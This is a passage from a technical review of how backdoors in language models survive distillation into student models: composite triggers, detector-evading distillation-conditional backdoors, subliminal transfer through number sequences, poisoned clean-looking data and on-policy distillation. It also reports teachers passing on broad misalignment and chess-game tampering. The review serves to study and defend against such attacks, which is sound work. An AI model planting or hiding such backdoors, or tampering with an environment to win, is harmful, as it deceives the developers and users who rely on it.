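The teacher prepared for both Alpaca and ShareGPT was easier to detect. It answered 12.3% of untriggered prompts in French, which almost any developer would notice.

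The backdoors in the harmful-request teachers were harder to notice. The Llama 3 teacher prepared for Alpaca complied with 3.1% of harmful requests without the trigger, compared with 10% for the clean model, and lost about two points on MMLU. It lost about nine points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, but a developer could easily mistake that drop for a side effect of ordinary fine-tuning.

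### Where composite triggers fail

De Muri and colleagues say in the conference version of their work that the backdoor can "often" transfer when the attacker knows only part of the distillation data, and they study cases in which it does not. The clearest failure is on mathematics. In the student distilled on mathematics, the French backdoor reached 10.6% when the attacker had prepared only for Alpaca, 2.5% when the attacker had also prepared for ShareGPT, and zero when code was added. It reached only 0.8% when the attacker prepared for the mathematics data as well, even though the method would then have included words common in those problems. Triggers designed for mathematics alone also transferred poorly to the other datasets.

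Word frequency therefore cannot explain everything. A possible reason is that a mathematical solution leaves the teacher little choice in what to write. If the teacher already gives one number or symbol nearly all the probability, a trigger word may barely change its probabilities, which leaves the student little to learn from. If the dataset is narrow, the student also may not apply what it learned from equations to the chat prompts used in the test.

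The method also depends on the form of distillation. In a later test by Mansurov and colleagues, the composite trigger reached 69.0% in a Qwen3 student trained to match the teacher's probabilities and 3.0% in one trained only on the teacher's text.

The attacker also needs considerable control over the teacher. De Muri and colleagues assume that the attacker trains the teacher directly and can predict at least the kind of data the developer will use for distillation. They leave open whether the attack would work if the attacker could poison only a small part of the teacher's training data or knew nothing about the distillation data.

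### Backdoors that only the student shows

Every attack so far leaves a backdoor in the teacher that a sufficiently thorough test might find. In *Taught Well Learned Ill*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) designed what they call a distillation-conditional backdoor. The teacher classifies images correctly with and without the trigger, but a student distilled from it on clean images misclassifies images that contain the trigger.

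They imagine an attacker who uploads a backdoored teacher model to a public platform that scans for backdoors. The model passes, and a developer who trusts the scan distils it. The attacker controls all of the teacher's training but does not know which detector the platform will use or which distillation method the developer will choose.

Chen and colleagues first took a teacher with a backdoor of Ge and colleagues' type and fine-tuned it until the correct class scored slightly higher than the attacker's on triggered images. They expected a distilled student to assign some of those images to the attacker's class, because students copy teachers imperfectly, but this often did not happen. They suggest this was because the fine-tuning was based only on the teacher's outputs, not on how distillation would change them.

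SCAR includes distillation in the attack. It starts from a trigger that the attacker has already optimised to survive distillation. An inner stage then distils the current teacher into a surrogate student for a limited number of steps. An outer stage adjusts the teacher's weights to make the teacher classify all images correctly, triggered or not, while the surrogate classifies ordinary images correctly and triggered ones wrongly. It is hard to work out how a change in the teacher's weights would affect a student that has not yet learned from it. SCAR estimates this with implicit differentiation, which calculates how the end point of one optimisation moves when its inputs change.

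Chen and colleagues tested several datasets, model designs and distillation methods, and report attack success rates below 2.2% in the teacher and above 52% in the student. The teacher also evaded seven detectors. One of them, Neural Cleanse, tries to reconstruct a trigger from a model's responses and flags the model if a suspiciously small change to the images is enough to change how it classifies them. Such a method has almost nothing to find in a teacher that classifies triggered images correctly.

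This is consistent with the proof that a perfectly hidden backdoor cannot pass through clean data. The teacher does not show the backdoor's effect on triggered images, but its probabilities on clean images must still differ from a clean teacher's.

As with Cheng and colleagues' word search, a trigger optimised in advance may fool some students of a clean teacher. The compromised teacher's contribution is therefore the difference between the 52% and the rate that the same trigger reaches in those students.

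No one appears to have demonstrated a distillation-conditional backdoor in a language model as of late 2026. SCAR repeatedly simulates distillation while it trains the teacher, which would take far more compute for a model with billions of weights. Text triggers are also harder to optimise, because an attacker can adjust an image by tiny amounts but can change text only by swapping whole tokens. Cheng and colleagues had to work around this in their search. The planted behaviour would also have to appear in a student that writes long answers, where a small shift in one probability may not change the output.

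## The case that unrelated training data can carry a trigger

A composite trigger survives distillation because its words also occur in the distillation data, so the attacker has to guess what the developer's prompts will contain. Research on subliminal learning suggests that an attacker might not need this overlap. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to it. In most experiments the trait passed on was a simple preference, but a few have tested whether a trigger can be passed on.

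### Preferences carried by numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in July 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in April 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) described the design and repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The teacher gets a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, telling it to love a certain animal and think about that animal all the time. It then continues short lists of three-digit numbers. A filter deletes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining lists. The student starts from the same model as the teacher but never receives the system prompt. Finally, the researchers ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings.

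The student often names the teacher's favourite animal, although its training data never mentioned animals. According to Nief and colleagues, Cloud's team found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, only preferences for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes transferred. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report that the effect also occurs with code and reasoning traces, and with teachers that acquired the trait through fine-tuning. Transfer from fine-tuned teachers matters here because a backdoor is also stored in the teacher's weights.

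Cloud and colleagues also passed on broad misalignment from teacher to student, in which a model that has learned one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, becomes malicious on unrelated subjects. Hughes (2026) reported in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that models can learn violent tendencies from one another even when the training data contains no reference to violence.

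The strength of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher prompted to love cats. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when they trained all its weights, and 87% of the time when they used LoRA at rank 1. The rank is the number of independent directions in which LoRA can change each weight matrix, so rank 1 constrains the student most.

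Nief and colleagues found that transfer disappeared under full fine-tuning and weakened at very low and very high LoRA ranks, and concluded that subliminal learning was an artefact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues found that the weak transfer at low ranks came from using one learning rate for every rank. After they tuned the rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the teacher's preference best. With 500,000 different sequences, every rank they tried transferred it strongly, and so did full fine-tuning. For higher-rank students, repeating 10,000 sequences 40 times did not make up for the lack of variety in the data. A small experiment that finds no transfer is therefore weak evidence that a larger one would find none.

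Training on numbers alone does not produce these preferences. Blank and colleagues measured how the teacher's system prompt shifts its activations, the intermediate values a model computes. Students of the prompted teacher developed a closely aligned shift, while control students, trained on numbers written under a neutral prompt, barely did. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, its students hardly acquired the trait.

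### Why a backdoor is a harder test

A preference for cats applies to every prompt, so a student that leans slightly towards cats whatever the user asks has learned most of that preference. A backdoor consists of a behaviour and the condition that triggers it, and number sequences contain examples of neither. A student trained on them might inherit nothing, the behaviour without its condition, or both, and it has a backdoor only if it inherits both.

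The student also has less to copy from a backdoor than from a broad trait, because a conditional rule hardly shifts the teacher's probabilities when the trigger is absent. The refusal backdoor that Mansurov and colleagues planted did not pass to students trained on number sequences as text.

Subliminal transfer is imprecise even for preferences. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) had each teacher favour one of 30 colours, animals or cities, then measured how much the student's probability of each rose. In 75.3% of their 900 tests, the log-probability of some other answer rose more than that of the teacher's favourite. For instance, a teacher prompted to favour emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". If training on numbers transfers a trigger condition just as imprecisely, the student might react to the wrong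 inputs, as Sumit and colleagues' teachers did when they refused after any odd ending.

Students can accidentally learn to show a trait mainly under a particular system prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with a system prompt in every training example telling the student that it was ChatGPT. At rank 8, the student named the wolf 97.9% of the time under that system prompt, 13.0% of the time with an empty one and 0.9% of the time under Qwen's default. The unmodified model named it 8.9% of the time. The system prompt works much like a trigger, but it was in all of the student's training examples, whereas a student that inherits a teacher's backdoor from numbers has to learn a trigger that never appeared in its data.

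### A French backdoor in number sequences

Dubiński and colleagues, three of whom had worked on Cloud's paper, tested this with their French backdoor, which a female name in the prompt triggers. They separately trained three teachers from Qwen3.5, a model with 9 billion weights. The teachers then continued 200,000 lists of three to nine integers, which contained no names or questions. The researchers kept about 90,000 answers and used logit distillation to train one student per teacher on them for 16 passes. The students started from the same base model as the teachers.

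The researchers also restricted the teacher's probabilities to the 29 tokens that occur in valid number sequences. The student therefore received no probabilities for French words, unlike in the football example, where logit distillation taught French directly through the small probability of "Le". The signal had to lie in how the teacher divided its probability among the tokens of a number list.

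They tested each student on 400 questions in each of seven conditions. In one condition, the questions had no name. The other six used female or male names in three setups, which had the names and question template from the teacher's training, new names, or a new template. The first three result columns below give the percentage of French answers to questions with a female name.

| Student | Names and template from teacher's training | New names | New template | Male name or no name | Student's margin gap | Teacher's margin gap |
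|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.0 | 11.8 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 35.3 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 12.2 | 13.5 | 0.0 | 10.5 | 41.5 |
| 3 | 38.8 | 36.8 | 28.2 | 0.0 | 15.6 | 49.5 |
| Mean | 23.5 | 20.2 | 17.3 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 42.1 |

All three students learned the condition along with the behaviour. At the end of training, they gave no French answers to 4,800 questions with a male name or no name. A language classifier had flagged a few answers as French, but the researchers read them and found that all were false alarms. The students also responded to female names that the teacher had never seen, so they had learned the category rather than a list of names. The base model presumably already distinguishes female from male names, which may make this condition easier to pass on than a meaningless string such as "tq".

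The zeros are slightly less conclusive than they look, because the students always wrote their most probable token, so a slight tendency towards French on other questions would not have shown up.

The margin gap measures inheritance more finely than the count of French answers. For a question $x$, let

$$m(x) = \log P(\text{French answer} \mid x) - \log P(\text{English answer} \mid x)$$

where the two answers are fixed reference texts. The gap is the average of $m$ over questions with a female name minus its average over questions with a male name:

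$$G = \overline{m}_{\text{female}} - \overline{m}_{\text{male}}$$

The students' gaps were between 25% and 32% of their teachers' gaps, so the three inherited similar shares of the backdoor. Their rates of French answers varied much more, from 15.0% to 38.8%. A student that always writes its most probable token switches to French only when French becomes more probable than English, so a modest difference in the gap can more than double the rate. In some runs, Dubiński and colleagues saw the gap grow but no French answers appear. Tests that only count triggered behaviour would miss these students, even though they inherited part of the backdoor.

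### What the French result depends on

The researchers selected the number sequences used to train the students. They discarded answers that the unmodified model would have written identically, scored the rest by how much more probable each was under the teacher than under the unmodified model, and kept the top half. An ordinary developer would have no reason to do this, but an attacker could do it before publishing a dataset of the teacher's answers.

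Selection of this kind can change a model's behaviour even without a teacher. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on lists of uniformly random numbers. They estimated how each number would push a model towards a chosen animal and left some numbers out of the training loss. This alone changed which animal the models named as their favourite. Their work is preliminary, and the selection by Dubiński and colleagues differs because it amplifies a signal that the teacher had already put into its answers. A run on unselected answers would show how much of the 23.5% depends on that amplification.

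Whether the French backdoor transfers also depends on which weights the researchers train. In the main experiment, they applied rank-8 LoRA to both teacher and student, but only to the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. When they also applied it to the other main layers of both models, the rate of French answers never exceeded 1.0%. Raising the student's rank to 32 did not restore transfer. Rank-1 LoRA on all of these layers, in both teacher and student, produced French answers 3.5% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues say that restricting LoRA to attention layers is not standard practice, so a developer who used common settings would probably have seen almost no transfer.

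Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with one teacher, applying LoRA only to the attention layers and varying the student's rank. The backdoor passed most strongly at ranks 3 to 8 and weakened from rank 32 upwards. Fully fine-tuned students did not acquire it at any learning rate, even though they matched the teacher's number probabilities as closely as the LoRA students did. A composite trigger, however, can pass to fully fine-tuned students.

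In Feng and colleagues' tests, animal preferences passed best when the student's LoRA had rank 1, whereas the backdoor needed a somewhat higher rank. They also found that the gap between French and English in their teacher depended on about three directions of weight change per layer. Both results are consistent with a condition being more complex than a preference. But they tested only one backdoored teacher, which was itself trained with rank-8 LoRA, so the best student rank may reflect the teacher's. More data might also make the backdoor transfer under full fine-tuning, as it did for the cat preference, but they tested the backdoor with no more than about 90,000 sequences.

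### The backdoor in sampled numbers

Dubiński and colleagues also trained one student on the teacher's written numbers alone, without its probabilities. They used 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many as before. The student first answered questions with female names in French after about 3.4 million training examples. The share of these questions it answered in French reached 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% two checkpoints later, at the final checkpoint. It gave no French answers to the other questions.

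Each rate comes from 400 questions, so the fall from 17.0% to 8.5% is a drop from 68 French answers to 34. That is too large to be chance in the sampling of questions, so the transfer was unstable. The 8.5% is the fairer estimate, because picking the best checkpoint after seeing the results tends to overstate the effect. The final student also responded to new names (8.2%) and a new template (7.8%), so it had learned a general condition like the others.

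This run is hard to compare directly with the logit-distilled students because its teacher was the base model with a steering vector (a fixed set of values added to its activations) instead of a fine-tuned model, and its student used rank-1 LoRA on all the main layers. The difference in dataset size also overstates the extra training. The logit-distilled students went through their 90,000 sequences 16 times, or about 1.4 million examples, and the student trained on text needed about two and a half times as many before its first French answer. However, its teacher had to write fifty times as many different sequences.

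Blank and colleagues explain subliminal learning as the student learning a fixed vector like the one that approximates the teacher's system prompt. A fixed vector need not produce French everywhere, because the model's later layers process it together with the rest of the prompt. It can therefore have different effects on answers to questions about Marie and Pierre, which may help explain how a condition can pass to the student.

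Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and say the results do not establish how much such transfer matters in production. That seems right for the backdoor. It passed to the student in all three main runs and carried over to new names and a new template, and Feng and colleagues reproduced the transfer. But it passed only under particular training settings, and always at well below the teacher's rate.

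The same group found that a teacher can also pass on a harmful tendency through number sequences. They steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment where the only way to win is to tamper with the game. Students trained on 100,000 of its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the unmodified model and at most 7.3% for students trained on numbers from other teachers. The cheating had no trigger, and these experiments did not include a behaviour that was both harmful and conditional.

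### When the behaviour passes without its trigger

Two researchers described a smaller experiment in a forum post, in which the condition did not carry over to the student models. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model to talk about owls whenever the prompt began with the word "mango". This teacher then answered ordinary instructions that did not contain the word. The researchers deleted answers that mentioned mangoes, owls or related words such as "nocturnal", and fine-tuned copies of the original model on the rest.

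The researchers made two teachers from different instruction datasets and distilled each on both datasets, which gave four students. They also trained two control students on the unmodified model's answers. When asked for a favourite animal without the trigger, the four students named owls more often than the controls did. Adding the trigger, "mango", lowered the rate in all four. The preference for owls had become weak and was present by default, rather than switched on by the trigger.

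The evidence is thin. The researchers tested each model with only ten prompts: one with no added word, one with "mango" and eight with other words or strings. The rates varied a good deal among the other words, and "coconut" also sharply reduced them, so the drop with "mango" may be noise. The difference in rates between these models and the controls is more convincing, because the rates were higher than the controls' across most prompts.

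The teachers' backdoors were also poorly hidden. The filter removed 3% to 5% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% of the control teacher's, and several of the removed answers discussed owls openly as if the trigger were present. The filter looked only for particular words, so it may have missed some owl-related text, and the students could have acquired the preference from that text without a hidden signal.

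Such leaks could also explain why the trigger disappeared. Every leaked answer followed a prompt without "mango", so any trace of owls that survived the filter taught the student to talk about owls without the trigger. The number sequences of Dubiński and colleagues contained no French, so there was no leaked French to teach a student to use the language regardless of the name in the prompt. Their teachers had also trained on English answers to male names, which may have given them a more precise trigger to pass on. The "mango" post does not test either explanation.

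### A condition planted in clean-looking text

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary text instead of numbers. The researchers prompted a teacher to favour a particular person, country or religion and to keep its answers short. The teacher answered instructions from the Alpaca dataset, and the researchers deleted any answer in which a word-pattern search or a second language model detected the preference. The remaining text looks like a dataset for teaching brevity. Students trained on it still came to name the teacher's favourite.

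The attack also works on students from other model families, unlike most number-sequence transfer. With data from a Gemma 3 teacher prompted to favour Ronald Reagan, a Llama 3.1 student named Reagan as its favourite on 74% of test questions, a Qwen3 student on 96% and a Gemma 4 student on only 6%. Students trained on clean data never named him as their favourite. The attack's strength depended on the share of the data that was poisoned. Using 2,000 poisoned answers in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as using 4,000 in 10,000. By contrast, Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share when the examples showed a trigger openly.

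The transfer between families suggests that the text contains faint meaning that any model could pick up, as well as patterns specific to one model. Feng and colleagues found direct signs of such meaning in the data that favoured Catholicism. About one row in 200 contained words such as "grace" or "reverence", which suggest the religion without naming it. A different language model, given the original judging instructions, rejected about half of the sampled rows with such words and 2% of the others. When the researchers generated a new dataset and filtered it with that stricter judge, students trained with rank-1 LoRA named Catholicism about half as often. "Unrelated" is therefore too strong a word for this data, although a person skimming it would probably notice nothing wrong.

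Draganov and colleagues then added a condition. In half of a 50,000-example dataset, the prompts had a faint slant towards Reagan and the answers a faint slant towards Catholicism. The other half was clean. They wanted the student to favour Catholicism only when a user's message touched on Reagan. They filtered out explicit references to either subject and trained four students: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 13 billion.

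They then asked each student the same 50 questions about its favourite religion in several ways: plainly, with an unrelated topic (robotics or jazz), with a mention of the United States, and with phrases about Reagan. Across the four students, Catholic answers were most common with the Reagan phrases, followed by mentions of the United States, and less common with the unrelated topics or no topic. The result held after the strictest filtering they tried.

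The learned condition was loose, since a mention of the United States was enough to produce part of the effect. The attack worked much less well when the researchers reversed the roles, so that Catholic themes were meant to trigger a preference for Reagan. Some of the rise may come from the questions, because asking about religion "in the context of Ronald Reagan" could change a clean model's answers too. Putting the same questions to students trained on clean data would separate the effect of the wording from that of the backdoor.

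The more basic limit is that no teacher in this experiment had a backdoor. The researchers used instructions to slant the prompts and answers, so the link between Reagan and Catholicism came from how they built the dataset. Ma's attack on image classifiers likewise used a clean teacher and poisoned distillation data. The experiment does show that text which looks clean can plant a condition in a student, which matters to anyone who trains on data from an untrusted source. A student distilled on the developer's own prompts would inherit a teacher's trigger in this way only if enough of those prompts faintly resembled the trigger and the teacher slanted its answers to them.

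## Whether the student learns from text or from probabilities

Dubiński and colleagues needed 50 times as many number sequences to pass their French backdoor through written text as through the teacher's probabilities. They also changed the kind of teacher, so the difference may not come only from using text instead of probabilities. Mansurov and colleagues compared the two methods more directly by using both to distill the same backdoored teachers on the same prompts.

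### The same backdoor distilled in four ways

The researchers built their teachers from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights and a Gemma 4 model that they call Gemma-4B. They trained each teacher on about 1,000 instructions. Half contained a trigger and were paired with one fixed refusal, and the rest were ordinary. They tried four triggers: the made-up word "BadMagic", the numbers 86465 and 19152, and a composite trigger made of the words "name", "difference" and "many", which they chose using De Muri and colleagues' method. The teachers refused 98.5% to 100% of prompts with the trigger and 2% to 5.5% of the same prompts without it.

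Each teacher had two students, one of its own size and one smaller. The researchers distilled with either 3,000 questions from Dolly, a public collection of human-written instructions, or 3,000 lists of numbers that the teacher continued. On each dataset, they trained one student on the teacher's text and another to match the teacher's probabilities for its 1,000 most likely tokens at every position. They trained all of the students' weights. A second language model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

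After text distillation, the students refused 1.72% of triggered prompts on average, slightly less than the 2.19% they refused before distillation. After logit distillation, they refused 20.47% on average, with 31.0% for students distilled on Dolly and 9.9% for those distilled on number lists. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts that each student refused after logit distillation on Dolly and, for comparison, the highest rate that any trigger reached after text distillation.

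| Student | "BadMagic" | 86465 | 19152 | Composite | Highest rate after text distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 16.5 | 10.5 | 17.0 | 69.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion weights | 11.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 19.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-4B | 41.5 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 85.5 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-2B | 17.0 | 27.0 | 22.5 | 56.5 | 5.5 |

The logit-distilled students in the table refused only 2.5% to 6% of prompts without the trigger, so the trigger accounts for most of the higher rates. The two text-distilled Gemma students that reached 5.5% showed no sign of inheriting the backdoor, since the same models refused 5.5% and 6.0% of those prompts before distillation.

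Each rate comes from a single training run. The rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests 200 test prompts, so a rate near 45% would have a sampling error of about 3.5 points. Training adds further variation, as Dubiński and colleagues' three identical runs ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%. The small differences between the two numeric triggers therefore mean little. The difference between text and logits is much more reliable, because on Dolly the logit-distilled student refused more often in all 16 pairings of student and trigger.

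A finer measure suggests that text distillation may have left some trace of the backdoor. Mansurov and colleagues also measured the probability each model gave to the teachers' refusal sentence after a triggered prompt. In Gemma-4B, the typical probability per token was about 4% before distillation, 25% after text distillation on Dolly and 56% after logit distillation. But they did not run the same test on students of a clean teacher, and training on Dolly answers might make a short, formal sentence more probable even if a clean teacher wrote them.

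### Knowledge that passed through text

The researchers also tested whether scientific knowledge passes through the same four kinds of distillation. They fine-tuned teachers on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and ARC-Challenge, which has easier ones, then distilled them on number lists and Dolly questions. The students learned this knowledge at least as well from text as from probabilities. On GPQA, students distilled on number lists gained an average of 3.2 points through text and 1.9 through logits, while those distilled on Dolly gained 4.8 points either way. The gains on ARC were 1.9 to 3.2 points.

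The GPQA gains are small in absolute terms. The test has 198 questions, so 4.8 points is nine or ten of them. When the researchers distilled the smaller Qwen3 student on number lists from a teacher that had never trained on GPQA, it gained 2.0 points, so only two or three questions can be attributed to the benchmark training. The ARC result for that student is firmer, because it scored 3.5 to 8.9 points higher with a benchmark-trained teacher than with a clean one in all four kinds of distillation.

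Mansurov and colleagues attribute the contrast to benchmark training, unlike a backdoor, affecting many ordinary answers. Work on misalignment fits this explanation. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 teachers to give bad advice or criticism on medicine or sport, then distilled them on other, harmless prompts after filtering out misaligned answers. The teachers gave misaligned answers to 83.3% of test prompts, compared with 6.7% for the original model. The rate was 57.6% for students trained on text and 71.5% for those trained on logits, so most of the effect passed through text.

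How complicated a property is may matter, as well as whether it is conditional. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a skill that is always active but hard to learn. A student trained on the teacher's unrelated text always answered in the right format, with four numbers, but its predictions were no better than guessing the average. When a student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities, its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the outputs. Like a condition, a complicated skill may need to be learned from probabilities because each sampled token carries very little information about it.

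### Rare triggers that passed anyway

The three rare triggers reached 41.5% to 46.0% in Gemma-4B, which is hard to reconcile with the argument that a backdoor does not pass to the student if its trigger is missing from the distillation data. "BadMagic" almost certainly never occurs in 3,000 questions from Dolly. De Muri and colleagues tested the same word in a Llama 2 teacher, and their student complied with only 0.7% of triggered requests. Mansurov and colleagues describe that earlier test as text distillation, which would explain the difference, but De Muri and colleagues state that they matched the teacher's probabilities.

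The two experiments differ in several other ways. The Llama 2 teacher's backdoor worked on 23.3% of triggered requests and the Gemma teacher's on all of them, so the Gemma student had a much stronger backdoor to inherit. The difference in the amount of training data should have favored inheritance in the Llama 2 student, but it inherited nothing after training on 52,000 instructions. The model family also matters, because the same rare triggers had a success rate of only 10.5% to 17.0% in the larger Qwen3 student.

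The planted behaviour is probably the most important difference. The Llama 2 teachers complied with harmful requests, and a tendency to comply hardly shows in answers to harmless questions. The Gemma teachers refused harmless requests, and a slight tendency to refuse can show at the first token of every answer in an ordinary dataset. Planting the refusal backdoor in Llama 2 and distilling it on Alpaca would help separate these explanations.

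Sumit and colleagues also trained students to match their teacher's probabilities, and those students hardly inherited a strong refusal backdoor with a rare trigger. But that result comes from an exact-match test, on which all of Mansurov and colleagues' students would also have scored zero.

It is also unclear what rule the Gemma and Qwen students learned. In the refusals that Mansurov and colleagues read, students often gave the trigger as the reason. One declined to write a database query because "BadMagic" was not valid syntax, and another treated 19152 as a mistyped year. With the composite trigger, many students replied that they did not understand the question, which the three stray words had made ungrammatical. The students may have learned to refuse prompts that contain something out of place. The researchers cannot rule this out because they did not test other odd strings.

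If that is what happened, the trigger's rarity gives less protection than it seems to. A teacher that is more likely to refuse whenever a prompt looks odd would also react to typing errors and unfamiliar names, which are common in ordinary datasets. A dataset without the trigger could therefore still contain many other odd-looking prompts.

Trigger rarity still affected how well the backdoor transferred. In De Muri and colleagues' experiments, five of the six rare-trigger teachers had much weaker backdoors than the composite-trigger teacher, which confounded the comparison. Here, all the teachers' backdoors were about equally strong. On Dolly, the composite trigger transferred better than the best rare trigger in every student, by 8 to 52 points. On number lists, where the words "name", "difference" and "many" are unlikely to appear, the composite trigger did worst, averaging 5.0% under logit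 distillation. The two numeric triggers averaged 13.5%, and 86465 reached 35.0% in Gemma-4B. The lists contained no five-digit numbers, but some models split numbers into single digits, and for those models every list would contain parts of the trigger.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer distils a teacher on 52,000 prompts, and 5,200 of them contain one word of the teacher's composite trigger. (This is realistic because the word "given", from De Muri and colleagues' trigger, occurs in 5,425 Alpaca instructions.) The teacher opens its answer with a refusal with probability 0.0001 on an ordinary prompt and 0.005 on a prompt containing that word.

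If the developer samples one answer per prompt at a temperature of 1, the 5,200 prompts produce about 26 refusals, compared with 0.5 from a clean teacher. At De Muri and colleagues' temperature of 0.7, there would be about three, assuming that nearly all the remaining probability sits on one token. With greedy decoding, which always takes the teacher's most likely token, there are none. Any filter that deletes refusals would remove the whole signal from the text.

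A student that matches probabilities is exposed to a fifty-fold rise on all 5,200 prompts, even if the teacher never writes a refusal. Matching only the top 1,000 tokens would still include the rise, because at most 200 tokens can have a probability of 0.005 or more.

A probability of 0.005 sounds harmless, but its effect on the log-odds is large:

$$\log\frac{0.005}{0.995} - \log\frac{0.0001}{0.9999} \approx 3.9$$

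If each of the three trigger words adds 3.9 to the log-odds of a refusal, and the effects add up as in the earlier model of a composite trigger, then together they raise the log-odds from −9.2 to about 2.5, a probability of about 93%. A student could therefore learn nearly the whole backdoor from answers that contain no visible sign of it.

With 26 refusals in the sampled text, a student could in principle learn that the word matters. With 3,000 prompts, as in Mansurov and colleagues' experiment, the same rates would give one or two refusals, and a student would probably learn nothing from them. Their result for text is therefore good evidence about small datasets but much weaker evidence about large ones.

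### Who can read a teacher's probabilities

Security researchers call text distillation a black-box method and logit distillation a grey-box one. An open-weight teacher provides the access that logit distillation needs, but the teacher and student must also share a vocabulary because the loss compares their probabilities for each token. De Muri and colleagues chose a Llama 3.2 student for their Llama 3.1 teacher partly for this reason.

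Storage can be an obstacle too. Saving all of the teacher's probabilities for 52,000 answers of 200 tokens each, with a vocabulary of 128,000 and two bytes per number, takes about 2.7 terabytes. Developers can avoid this by running the teacher during training or by saving only the probabilities of the most likely tokens.

A closed service normally returns only text, or at most the probabilities of a few likely tokens, so its customers can rarely train a student on the teacher's full probabilities. A refusal with a probability of 0.005 would often fall outside those few tokens, which makes these customers less exposed to faint signals of this kind. Developers who distil from open-weight models are the most exposed, and those are also the models that an attacker can most easily alter and upload again.

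### When the student writes the text

In late 2026, two groups tested whether backdoors pass through on-policy distillation, in which the teacher only scores the student's own answers. Both found that the backdoors pass to the student when some of the developer's prompts contain the trigger.

*Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (Luo, Qi and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who uses on-policy distillation to make a model safer. The paper's Qwen2.5 teachers refused harmful requests more reliably than the original models but complied when the word "SUDO" followed the request. The students trained for eight passes on 1,000 clean prompts and 10 to 100 triggered ones. With 30 triggered prompts, a student with 3 billion weights, trained by a teacher of the same size, complied with 66.1% of harmful requests with the trigger and 3.5% of those without it. Before distillation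 it had complied with 33.0% of harmful requests without the trigger, so a developer who tested it only on such requests would conclude that the training had worked.

With 10 triggered prompts, the same student complied with 2.4% of triggered requests after eight passes and about 67% after sixteen. Smaller students needed more triggered prompts. A student with 1.5 billion weights was distilled from the 3-billion-weight teacher for eight passes. It showed almost no backdoor with 30 triggered prompts, but with 100 it complied with 98.4% of triggered requests.

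*On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* compares on-policy distillation with the older methods. The teacher and student were both Llama 3.2 models with 3 billion weights. The backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger, which was an uncommon word, such as "atlas", worked naturally into the text. The trigger appeared in 2% of the prompts.

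| Method | Who writes the answers | ASR (%) | FTR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text distillation | Teacher | 56.7 | 6.7 |
| Logit distillation | Teacher | 61.7 | 8.3 |
| Logit distillation, swapped KL | Teacher | 53.3 | 16.7 |
| On-policy distillation, swapped KL | Student | 89.2 | 15.8 |

Training on the teacher's text passed on the backdoor nearly as well as training on its logits in this experiment, because about 190 triggered prompts let the teacher write out the planted behaviour. The poor transfer through text in Mansurov and colleagues' experiment therefore applies to triggers missing from the data. The five-point advantage of logits is smaller than the reported spread in either result.

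On-policy distillation did better than all three. The swapped loss cannot be the reason, because it did no better than text when the teacher wrote the answers. The difference seems to come from having the teacher score the student's own words. When the student refuses a triggered request, the teacher gives that refusal a very low probability, and the loss strongly penalizes it. Deleting the student's harmful answers before the teacher scored them left the backdoor passing at similar rates. Replacing the teacher's scores with the average of its scores for the triggered and clean versions of each prompt cut the gap between ASR and FTR almost to zero. The student must therefore have learned the trigger condition from differences between the teacher's probabilities for the two versions.

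How much information the teacher gives at each position also matters here. Developers often have the teacher score only the token the student wrote, which uses fewer resources than scoring the student's few most likely tokens. Luo and colleagues found that this delayed the backdoor's transfer. With 10 triggered prompts and models of 3 billion weights, the student complied with 44.7% of triggered requests after twelve passes when the teacher scored the top 16 tokens, and with 1.9% when it scored one. With 30 triggered prompts, the rates were close by then, at 73.2% and 67.2%.

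Broad traits pass to the student in on-policy distillation without any such prompts. In Askin and colleagues' experiment, on-policy students gave misaligned answers 67.2% of the time, close to the rate for logit distillation, although the teacher had scored only tokens that the students wrote on harmless topics.

A backdoor whose trigger never appears in the prompts would probably pass less easily. In the worked example, the student's own answers would open with a refusal about once in 10,000, so across the 5,200 prompts the teacher would score that opening about 0.5 times on average. The total push towards refusal would be about thirteen times weaker than the push from the 26 refusals in sampled text. An attacker can avoid this by getting the trigger into the prompts. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* assumes that developers use either public datasets or prompts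 that the teacher's publisher supplies with the model, and in the second case a malicious publisher could easily include the trigger.

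## Whether teacher and student must share a base model

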